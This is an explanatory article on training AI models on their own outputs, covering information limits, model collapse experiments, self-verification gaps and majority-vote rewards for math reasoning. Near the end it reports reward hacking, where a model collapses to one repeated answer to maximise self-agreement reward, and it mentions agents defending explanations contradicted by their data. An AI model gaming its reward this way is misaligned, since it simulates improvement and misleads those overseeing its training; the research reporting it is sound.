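# Where AI systems trained on their own outputs get their ground truth

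## What a model can and cannot learn from its own outputs

Self-training means training an AI model on outputs that the model, or an earlier version of it, generated. Those outputs may be text, solutions to mathematics problems, moves in a board game or predicted shapes of proteins. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons developers use the method. Expert-made training data is scarce and expensive, and human feedback offers less guidance once a model performs about as well as the people giving it. Interest has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) found fewer than ten papers per quarter in early 2024 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

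The central difficulty is obtaining ground truth, which is the correct answer or outcome as fixed by something other than the model being trained. A model can produce a million answers in an afternoon, but those answers are ungraded, and self-training methods differ greatly in where the grades come from. Yang and colleagues use the "self" in "self-improvement" to mean only that the process runs without continuous human supervision, so a teacher model, a proof checker or a set of automatic tests may still grade the answers. A closed loop is stricter, because every label, score and piece of feedback comes from the model itself. Chen and colleagues complain that the field's vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) tends to blur such differences.

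### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, typically billions of them. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs the model over a huge collection of text, mostly written by people, and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is the logarithm of one over the probability the model gave it. In base 2, a token given a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a token given a probability of one eighth has a loss of 3 bits. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times.

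After initial training, developers refine the model for particular tasks, a stage known as post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes post-training as a growing focus of efforts to improve AI capabilities. Most self-training of language models also happens at this stage.

A training signal is whatever determines the direction in which a model's parameters change. In pretraining, the signal is the next token of a real document. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) compares three ways a signal can enter after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies a target answer and training makes that answer more probable. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several candidate answers, a check discards the ones that fail, and training makes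 the rest more probable. In reinforcement learning, a verifier (a program, person or model that judges whether an output is right) gives each output a numerical score called a reward, so no target answer is needed. Training then makes outputs with above-average reward more probable and the others less probable.

The self-training loop combines these pieces in four steps. First, the model answers each question many times, and the answers vary because a program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A verifier then scores the answers, and a selection rule keeps those with good scores. Finally, the program retrains the model on the kept answers as though they were correct, and the new model begins the next round. Researchers call an answer used this way a pseudo-label. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that most self-improvement methods up to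 that time followed this cycle, with the same model writing and judging the answers.

### Facts, exceptions and criteria of success

Three kinds of information can be missing from such a loop, and they go missing for different reasons.

Facts are the simplest case, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as an example. Nothing else about a person determines the date, so a model can learn it only from a text that states it. Einstein's birthday appears in so many texts that models seldom get it wrong, while a neighbour's may appear in none. *Innovation* (2026) restates a theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024) about calibrated models, whose confidence matches how often they are right. Under some simplifying assumptions, such a model must invent facts at a rate roughly equal to the missing mass, which is the probability that a fact from the world at large is missing from the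 training data. If a fifth of such facts are missing, about a fifth of the facts the model generates will be false.

An exception is a case that breaks a pattern the model has learned. Suppose a bus leaves a village at 8:10 every weekday except on the day of the local fair. The training data contains the ordinary timetable hundreds of times and the notice about the fair once. The model will nearly always answer 8:10 when asked about the day of the fair, and if its answers become the next round's training data, the notice will have even less influence. Li and colleagues describe this as under-sampling of the tail, the rare part of a distribution. Repeated often enough, it leads to model collapse, in which the model loses rare content first and then quality.

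Criteria of success are harder to define. If a man asks for a speech for his sister's wedding, how good a draft is depends on the sister, the guests and how long they will listen, and a library of wedding speeches isn't enough to judge it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that a change a system makes to itself is an improvement only relative to some criterion, and that the criterion must stay meaningful while the system changes.

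Li and colleagues trained a judge model to decide whether answers met a user's requirements. In one variant, they gave it no list of requirements, so it had to infer them from the conversation. Each round of training used the judge's own earlier verdicts. The judge became stricter with every round, accepting fewer of the same answers until it rejected nearly all of them, though its individual critiques looked plausible throughout. Li and colleagues report this as an observation from ongoing work and give no figures, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't establish how large it is.

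### Why a closed loop adds no information

The argument against closed loops rests on a standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality. The inequality uses mutual information, I(A; B), the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. This is zero if B has nothing to do with A, and one bit if B settles a yes-or-no question about A that started at even odds.

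For a model and its outputs, the inequality reads:

I(world; output) ≤ I(world; model)

It holds whenever the output depends only on the model and on random draws that have no connection with the world. The proof takes a few lines. One can count the information that the model and the output together carry about the world in two ways, starting from either of them:

I(world; model) + I(world; output | model) = I(world; output) + I(world; model | output)

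The vertical bar means "given that we already know". Once we know the model, its output adds only randomness, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the retrained model. The next model depends only on the current model, its outputs and more random draws, so it too can hold no more information about the target than the current model does. The only assumption is that no outside signal about the target enters, so the result holds for any method of generating the data or training the model.

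Suppose a shopkeeper tossed a fair coin this morning and no text mentions the result. If a model asked about the toss answers "heads" 70% of the time, its chance of being right is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3, or 50%. Out of a thousand guesses, about 700 will be "heads", so a majority vote yields "heads", and retraining on that answer may raise the rate from 70% to 99%. The chance of being right is still 50%. Any other way of combining the guesses ends in "heads" with some probability q that has no connection with the coin, so its expected accuracy is also ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. Researchers use the term "sharpening" for this kind of training, which makes a model more certain of answers it already favoured, whether they are right or wrong.

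One glimpse of the outside world changes the result. Suppose a customer saw the coin and reports such things correctly nine times out of ten. Training on that report lifts expected accuracy to 90%, and the report is worth about 0.53 bits. Li and colleagues give the general bound for an outside signal S:

I(world; next model) ≤ I(world; current model) + I(world; S | current model)

The added term is the information in the signal that the model doesn't already have. Random sampling adds nothing to this term, because it only produces the varied outputs that the signal is used to select from.

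A closed loop can still raise a test score, because the inequality limits information, and a model often makes poor use of the information it has. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer to each of 100 yes-or-no questions 60% of the time, and that answer is right for 70 of them. With one sampled answer per question, the model gets an average of 70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 54 correct. Training it to always give its preferred answer raises the score to 70 without adding any new facts. But on the other 30 questions, which may be the exceptions, the model used to give the correct answer 40% of the time and now never does.

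Wang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they ran a method called R-Zero for 15 rounds on a small Qwen3 model. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another copy answers them, with no outside answer key. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4, and the decline began at round 9. The inequality alone does not predict the decline, since it allows information to stay level forever. Li and colleagues attribute such losses to practical imperfections, namely that each round works from a finite sample and training never fits it exactly.

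### What computation can add

The inequality implies that AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing itself, learned next to nothing, because it started from rules and a learning procedure that are both short to write down. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build their reply to the inequality on this example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They regard the conclusion as plainly wrong and trace the error to classical information theory's assumption that a learner has unlimited computation. Under that assumption, anyone who knows the rules of chess already knows everything that follows from them.

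Multiplication is a simpler example. The product of 7,919 and 6,841 is 54,173,879. Anyone with the two factors and unlimited computing power can compute the product, so in the classical sense it adds no information. A model that has to answer in one step may still get the middle digits wrong. If the same model can do long multiplication line by line, it can work out thousands of products slowly, train on the results and become better at answering in one step. The products were implicit in what the model could already do, but computing them put them in a form that a learner with limited computing power can use.

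To measure this, Finzi and colleagues introduce epiplexity. A dataset can be described by a program that captures its patterns and a list of corrections for everything the program fails to predict. The program has to run within a fixed time budget T. In the description with the smallest total length, the length of the program is the data's epiplexity for that budget, which is the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing power can extract. The length of the corrections is the time-bounded entropy, which is the amount of information that looks random to that learner. In symbols, P* is the program that minimises |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] within the time budget, where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average length of the corrections. The epiplexity is |P*|.

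Nobody can search through all programs, but the quantity can be estimated from training runs. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is small for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once and stays down. A large area means the model kept finding structure for a long time.

The paper's plainest demonstration uses cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Each run applied a rule 48 times to a random row of 64 cells, and language models were trained to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15 the pattern repeats, and the models learned it almost immediately. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because the result looks random to any learner of their size. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling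 throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short to write down and take the same amount of computation to run, so the difference comes from what they produce. This is good evidence that deterministic processing can create learnable structure but often does not.

A second experiment bears on whether such structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one listing the moves before the final position and the other listing them after it. Putting the position first makes the moves harder to predict, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models from the two formats did equally well at chess puzzles, but the position-first models were clearly better at estimating which side had the advantage.

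The argument supports using self-training to learn the consequences of known rules, as in arithmetic, games and mathematical proofs. The model or its environment must contain the correct rules, and someone or something must carry out the steps without error. The argument does not support using self-training to learn unseen facts. The 50% limit on the shopkeeper's coin applies even to a learner with unlimited computing power.

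Tests on recent models fit this. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The stock prices appear often on the web, but the lottery numbers hardly ever do. The models could not reliably both produce and recognise the lottery numbers for any year. Letting the models reason for longer did not meaningfully change how often they produced a correct fact on any of the three subjects.

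A learner can work out some exceptions from rules it already knows, such as an odd consequence of the rules of chess, but it has to be told about others, such as a village fair. Chess also has a criterion for success because its rules define checkmate, whereas a wedding speech has no such criterion. Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, but not whether that structure is relevant to a given task.

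### The generation–verification gap

If a closed loop can only make better use of what the model already holds, it is worth knowing how much better. Song and colleagues define a quantity for this, the generation–verification gap. It is the model's accuracy after filtering its answers by its own scores, minus its accuracy before:

gap(f) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

Here f is the model, J is its average accuracy, and f[w] is the model's answers reweighted by the scores w that it gave them. In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest.

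Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 40 of them correct, and then judges them itself. It accepts 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the 50 it keeps is 60%, up from 40%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A more lenient judge might accept 30 of the correct answers and 45 of the wrong ones. Accuracy among those 75 is still 40%, so the gap is zero, because the judge accepted three-quarters of both the correct and the wrong answers. If the judge accepts a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, the gap is negative and each round makes the model worse.

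A positive gap is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the information the model uses to tell its good answers from its bad ones was already in its parameters. Filtering adds that information to the set of answers.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models from 2023 and 2024. On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering by its own judgement changed the result by less than one percentage point. Smaller models gained no more from filtering. A model that doesn't know a fact generally can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's score from 9% to about 26%, because a completed grid is much easier to check than to find. The smaller Qwen-2 models still gained nothing, because they couldn't do even this easier task.

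The gap also closes quickly. When the same researchers repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from round to round when they sampled a handful of answers per question, but fell when they sampled a large number. Their tentative explanation is that the models could not recognise rare correct answers and so trained them away, as with the 30 lost questions in the worked example.

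Later work complicates the result on facts. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight small open models and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 showed the same pattern on basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score about half the time, but when asked whether a given score was correct, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. So models can be better at recognising facts than producing them, at least for facts that the training data covers thinly. But the researchers supplied the true score in these tests, whereas a model training in a closed loop has to come up with it first.

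The same study found a weakness in models as judges. After training on an updated version of an invented fact, models gave the new answer when asked an open question but still confirmed the old answer as well as the new one, so a model judging answers in that state will accept out-of-date ones.

### Which checks are more reliable

When a model can no longer improve by judging its own outputs, further improvement depends on another verifier. Chen and colleagues rank the options from most to least reliable, starting with formal checkers and ending with the model's own confidence.

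| Check | How it decides | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checkers, such as proof checkers | Fixed logical rules, applied to every step | A valid proof of a badly worded statement |
| Execution and tests | A run of the program, and a comparison with expected results | Errors in cases that the tests leave out |
| Learned judges, such as a second language model | Patterns from earlier examples of good and bad outputs | Errors beyond the judge's competence, and outputs that play to its biases |
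| The model's own confidence | The model's probabilities, or agreement among its answers | Confident mistakes |

In the surveyed papers, the more convincing cases of self-improvement tend to come from the upper rows. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and their caution is justified. Nobody has put the four kinds of check on a common scale, and a careful learned judge may well beat a test suite with only three tests. The methods in the upper rows also work on problems, such as code and mathematics, where progress is easiest to demonstrate.

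The evidence about the bottom row is better. Chen and colleagues' survey describes the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds with no outside feedback. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly rephrased themselves. A single verification step at the third round led them to produce more new content again. The survey also covers work by Tan and colleagues, which suggests that confidence makes a poor reward because it most rewards the mistakes the model is surest of.

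The more reliable checks cover fewer tasks. A proof checker handles only formal statements, and tests work only on outputs that a computer can run. A learned judge can score nearly anything, including a wedding speech, and the model's own confidence is available for every answer it gives. Developers often use the weaker checks because the task allows nothing stronger. Li and colleagues add that these weaker checks can still work if they do not change during training. A fixed set of written requirements, or a judge that does not train alongside the model, remains an outside signal from one round to the next. Their drifting judge failed because it learned from its own verdicts.

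Even with the strongest check, someone must first choose what to check for. Chen and colleagues place that choice before their whole ranking of checks, and they note that a loop can be accurate and stable while pursuing a goal that is no longer worthwhile. The evidence on this is scattered. In one set of simulated physics experiments they cite, AI agents reached the correct answer while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted, so a check on the final answer would have passed them.

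## Language models trained on text they wrote

In the self-training loop with the least outside input, a language model writes text and the next model trains on it as though people had written it, with no verifier to check it. Few developers would do this on purpose, but it can happen by accident because they collect much of their training text from the web, some of which language models now write. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to the later models and called the result model collapse.

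### The 2024 experiment

The researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model only on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original, and trained each later model on its predecessor's continuations in the same way.

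Such experiments usually measure damage by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the model's average loss in bits. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations. When they added a random 10% of the original data to each round of training, performance got only slightly worse.

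Later models wrote more text that the original model rated as highly probable, and less that was unusual. They also wrote some sequences that the original model would never have produced, because errors had built up over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To test whether repetition was the cause, the researchers penalised repeated phrases, but the later models then did even worse.

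Every continuation in this loop started from 64 tokens of real text, so the loop was not fully closed. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) instead had OPT-125m write from an empty prompt for ten generations, and its perplexity on real text rose from 47 to 102. When newly drawn human text made up 10% of each round's data, perplexity levelled off at 68, and with 50% it levelled off at 52.

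### Why rare content goes first

An item that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the data can drop out of a fresh sample of 1,000 by chance. Each draw misses it with probability 0.999, so all 1,000 draws miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In general, an item with frequency π is missing from a sample of n with probability (1 − π)^n. For a sample of 1,000, that probability is about 0.004% at a frequency of 1 in 100 and 90% at 1 in 10,000.

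A model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives any item missing from that data a probability of zero, so the item cannot return in later samples. An item that survives one round can still disappear later, because its count changes at random each round. Its average count across many parallel runs stays the same because random gains and losses balance out, but once its count reaches zero in a run, it stays there. The 1-in-1,000 item has disappeared from about 53% of runs after two rounds and from about 84% after ten. Eventually a single item fills the dataset, and each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

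Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each model fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous model's curve, the curve's width eventually shrinks to zero and its centre drifts away from the true value.

Le used the mathematics of neutral drift, the random loss of rare variants in population genetics, to predict how many rare words would survive. The test used models that predict each word from counts of which words followed the previous two. The first model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each of its twelve successors learned from a text of the same length written by the previous model. At the end, 20% of the rare words remained, exactly as predicted. On *Moby-Dick*, the predicted and actual shares were both 18%. Le did not adjust the predictions to fit the results, so the match is strong evidence that chance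 in sampling explains the loss in counting models.

The prediction was less accurate for OPT-125m. Drift alone would have left 33% of the rare words after ten generations without human text, but 59% survived. Le says this is probably because every generation restarted from Meta's original parameters, which still held words that had vanished from the training text. The rule that a lost item never returns therefore holds strictly only for a model with no memory beyond its training text.

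### A billion tokens per round

OPT-125m is tiny by current standards. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed that papers reporting collapse usually used toy models and plain generated text, while papers reporting self-improvement used strong models, careful prompts and filters. To test whether model strength explained the difference, they tried the same training on plain generated text with OLMo-2, a family of capable open models whose training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote one billion tokens and then trained on them.

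The table gives the results when the model wrote from an empty prompt. The average covers six benchmarks, including Natural Questions, which mainly tests recall of facts.

| Round | 7B model, average | 7B model, Natural Questions | 13B model, average | 13B model, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 29.0 | 65.3 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 28.3 | 64.5 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 26.9 | 64.2 | 32.9 |
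| 3 | 58.6 | 26.0 | 63.6 | 33.0 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, factual recall fell more than twice as far as the average, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 59.8 to 59.4. That would fit the loss of rare facts and the earlier finding that models can recognise facts they fail to produce. The larger model's results fit less well, since its biggest drop was on DROP, a test of reading comprehension.

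The researchers also tried starting each text with 3 or 64 tokens from the real training corpus. For all six combinations of model size and prompt length, the average was lower after the third round than at the start, by between 0.9 and 2.2 points. These drops are small, but chance is unlikely to explain why all six averages fell.

Filtering the generated text by perplexity could prevent the drop in the model's average score but did not raise it above its starting point. Nakamura and colleagues had the 7B model write three billion tokens, measured each text's perplexity under the model itself (lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model), and trained on only the lowest, middle or highest third. After one round, the averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text and 59.9 before any self-training.

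This is probably because perplexity measures how expected a text is, and an expected text can still be false. Filters of this kind can also speed up the loss of rare content. In Le's experiment on Darwin, keeping the text that a reference model rated most likely preserved 2% of the rare words, compared with 20% with no filter. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56% of them, but the resulting model predicted real text worse than the unfiltered one did, presumably because it had kept rare words without the sentences that gave them meaning.

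As a control, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same models on one billion tokens of Dolmino-Mix, the corpus that OLMo-2's developers used for its second stage of training. The 7B model's average score rose to 60.6, with gains on all six tests. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5 after one round of training on its own text. The training settings therefore did not cause the decline.

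The cause is less clear. Measured diversity had no consistent relation to the scores. When GPT-4o judged whether the 7B model's unprompted texts or real ones were better training material, it chose the model's text 11% of the time after the first round and 1.4% after the third. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that poor quality is a major factor and that published cases of self-improvement probably succeeded because of human-designed pipelines. Their experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, since it included no such pipeline.

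### Keeping the original data

In the experiments described so far, each round's text mostly replaced the earlier training data, whereas old web pages generally stay up when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reported that adding model-written data to the real data, instead of replacing the real data, prevented collapse. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* found the same in language-model fine-tuning and in two kinds of simple statistical model, and *Collapse or Thrive* confirmed that replacement led to collapse in all three settings.

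*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) gives a simple example in which a model has to learn one number, the mean of a bell curve with variance 1. Estimating it from n real samples leaves an error with variance 1/n. If each later model learns only from n samples generated by the one before it, it inherits the earlier error and adds a new one with variance 1/n, so after T rounds the error has variance T/n.

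If the samples accumulate instead, the model in round t averages over t batches. The random error in the newest batch then has a weight of only 1/t and adds 1/t² to the variance, in units of 1/n:

variance after T rounds = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²) / n

This sum never exceeds 1.65. After 100 rounds, replacement gives a variance of 100/n and accumulation gives 1.63/n. Xu and colleagues describe another way to contain the error, which is to discard the old data but generate more samples each round. If the number of samples doubles each round, the variance never exceeds 2/n. They show that for unbiased estimates, the number of samples per round has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

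Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved a much more general result for accumulating data. Each round adds n samples from the latest model, so the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

distance from the true parameters after T rounds ≤ C √(log(4d/δ) / n)

where d is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The number of rounds does not appear on the right-hand side, although n has to grow slowly with it, at about the rate of a power of log T.

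The proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, that its probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, and that every small change in the parameters has a detectable effect on the data. The last condition is doubtful for large neural networks, where many parameter changes barely affect the output. Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. They also show that some conditions of this kind are necessary, by constructing families of models in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though the training set still contains all the original data.

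Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found in *Lost in Retraining* that adding even a single real data point to each round of training can prevent collapse, however many points the model generates for itself. They studied exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve, and caution that large neural networks work under very different conditions.

A model can avoid collapse in this way and still be inaccurate. In the bell-curve example, adding one real point per round to a large number of generated ones keeps the variance of the error at about 1/2, the same as for an estimate from two real observations. A model that began with 1,000 real observations would lose nearly all it had learned from them before becoming stable.

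None of these remedies brings the average error below 1/n, the level the first model reached from the real data alone. This is expected from the data processing inequality, since retained data and extra samples only protect information the model has already received.

Retained data can also go out of date. In Le's model of this, φ is the chance that fresh data supply a given fact in each round, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and u is the chance that it changes in the world. The share of facts that the model has right settles at

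φ / (1 − (1 − φ) σ (1 − u))

With perfect copying, a 10% chance of fresh supply and a 5% chance of change, the share is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 69%. With no fresh supply, the share falls to zero. Le tested the formula on a language model that learned 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between rounds, and found that outdated answers became more common as the rate of change rose. Models that started from their predecessor's parameters retained more when the facts stayed fixed but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed.

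### Does a vanishing outside share guarantee collapse?

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that a system that trains on its own outputs must degenerate as the outside share of its data approaches zero. One theorem covers the case where the share is already zero and each model fits a finite sample from the last. Variety then shrinks until only a few outputs remain, just as the rare items disappeared above. A second theorem follows the error in the model's mean when the outside share, α, is shrinking:

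next error = (1 − α) × current error + noise

In each round, the outside data move the model a fraction α of the way back to the truth, while the noise moves it in a random direction. As α approaches zero, this correction disappears and the error follows a random walk.

The equation is sound, but a vanishing outside share doesn't guarantee collapse, because the error also depends on the noise. If α and the noise variance s² are constant, the variance of the error settles at about s²/(2α). With a fixed amount of noise, a smaller outside share therefore means a larger error, limited only by the range of possible values. But a developer can reduce the noise by using more samples. In the loop with one real point among M generated ones, α and s² are both about 1/M, so the error variance stays at 1/2 however small the real share becomes. Accumulating data reduces the noise even faster, which is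 why Barzilai and Shamir could prove that the error stays bounded while the real share vanishes.

Zenil's first theorem also assumes that the model has enough capacity to overfit its sample. A model that copies its sample exactly loses whatever the sample omits, but OPT-125m kept many more rare words than exact copying would have allowed, partly because of its original parameters. OLMo-2 declined by one or two points in three rounds, which is the direction Zenil predicts, but it was still far from having only a few outputs left.

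Both theorems describe a model that imitates everything it wrote, without selection. Zenil accepts that a game engine or a compiler can support self-improvement because it supplies perfect ground truth. He argues that nothing comparable exists for open-ended language or the physical world, and that a learned judge would collapse along with the model. He does not prove the claim about judges separately. Models that reward their own answers can fail this way, and the claim is plausible for any judge that keeps learning from the model's outputs, but a judge that stays fixed behaves differently.

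Zenil also concludes, in the paper's title, that artificial general intelligence is not near. That requires another premise, which Zenil calls the autonomy requirement, that a self-improving system must eventually rely mainly on its own outputs rather than on a lasting outside source. But a system could stop using human text and still learn from programs it runs or experiments it performs. Zenil's own proposal, which combines statistical learning with symbolic programs and tests of cause and effect, depends on outside checks of this kind.

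### Filtering by an imperfect verifier

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when a fixed but fallible verifier filters the model's outputs. They used linear regression, in which a model learns weights and predicts a number from the weighted sum of its inputs. The verifier has its own estimate of the weights, but its only output is whether it accepts each data point the model generates. It accepts points close enough to its own prediction, and the next model trains on them.

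In the short run, filtering has two opposing effects. A model that has seen little real data makes large random errors, and discarding generated points far from the verifier's prediction reduces them. But the verifier is slightly wrong, so filtering introduces its bias. One round of training improves the model when the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias. This is most likely when real data is scarce, the verifier is nearly right, and many generated points pass the filter.

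A stricter filter can increase a model's error, even when the verifier knows the exact truth. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, found that when training updates only some of the parameters, tightening the threshold lowers the error at first, then raises it because too few samples survive. They also found that moderate randomness in the generated answers can help. If the answers vary too little, the ones that pass come mostly from questions the model could already answer well, so training on them teaches it little.

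In the long run, the verifier's bias determines where the model ends up. Yi and colleagues proved that repeated rounds of training make the model converge to the weights the verifier treats as correct, as long as the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the final weights.

Early gains from filtering can reverse. For example, a bus ride might take 10 minutes, while the model estimates 7 and the verifier estimates 11. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model and the verifier, the model's estimate rises to 7.8, then 8.4, and reaches 9.95 after six rounds. It then passes 10 and approaches 11. The final error of 1 minute is smaller than the original 3, so the filtering helped, but stopping after six rounds would have been better. A model that started at 9.5 would end up worse. Over many rounds, a verifier improves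 the model only if the verifier's squared error is smaller than the model's average squared error at the start.

Yi and colleagues saw early gains of this kind in two experiments outside linear regression. In one, a small language model wrote news summaries, and the filter kept those that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, they stayed close to the starting score.

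The other experiment used an image generator that began with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures chose the most realistic tenth of the generator's outputs. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 pictures. The first generator never trained on the other 59,500 pictures, but information from them reached it through the verifier's choices. When the verifier was trained on fewer real pictures, the generator stopped improving early or began to get worse.

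## Mathematical reasoning rewarded by the model's own agreement

A language model can also act as its own verifier. In mathematics, where most problems have one short final answer, the simplest way to do this is by voting. The model solves each problem many times, and the answer it reaches most often becomes the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning then rewards the solutions that agree with it:

reward = 1 if a solution's final answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

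Suppose five solutions to a problem end in 12, 12, 7, 12 and 9. The pseudo-label is 12, so the rewards, computed without an answer key, are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.6. Training makes the three solutions with above-average reward more probable and the other two less probable. If all five had agreed, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

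The method relies on common answers being right more often than rare ones. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over five samples is then right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right only 32% of the time. With 101 samples, the figures are about 98% and 2%, so taking more samples makes the vote more accurate only if the model is right more than half the time.

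Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, which helps the correct answer win a vote. If the model is right 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice, two correct answers out of five are enough to win, and it gets at least two correct 66% of the time. Voting is most likely to fail on problems where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

### Early gains and later collapse

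Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this reward to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with 32 solutions per problem. For comparison, they repeated the training with oracle supervision, which rewards solutions that match the true answers. They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems taken mostly from a competition training site. They tested the models on competition problems that were in none of these sets.

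On MATH and AIME, the model trained by voting matched the best accuracy of the model trained on true answers, about twice that of the original model. On DAPO, the two performed similarly at first, but the voting model peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly. The voting model's peak accuracy was about 75% of the other model's final accuracy.

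As accuracy fell, the reward jumped to nearly its maximum. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving at what it was meant to measure. If a model answers "4" to every question, its answers always agree, so it gets full reward. The same collapse occurred on MATH when training went through the problems more than twice.

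Stopping training in time prevents the damage, but the reward can't be used to decide when to stop because it keeps rising. Shafayat and colleagues instead used the true answers to track accuracy on 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to find a good stopping point. They never trained the model on these answers, but they used them to choose which version to keep, so the successful procedure was not strictly a closed loop.

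Two other remedies used no true answers. In one, the researchers labeled every problem once, by a vote among the original model's answers, and kept those pseudo-labels throughout training. This was about as accurate as repeating the vote at each step and much more stable, which fits the earlier evidence that a fixed judge is safer than one trained on its own verdicts. In the other, they trained only on the one-third of DAPO problems where the votes agreed most. Accuracy held up over three passes through the data and came close to that of training on the full set with true answers.

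### Why agreement sharpens the model

Votes are one of several rewards a model can give itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared them with rewards based on the model's confidence, which need only one solution at a time. One is the probability of the whole solution, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Others average the model's certainty over the tokens, for example by measuring how far its next-token probabilities are from an even spread.

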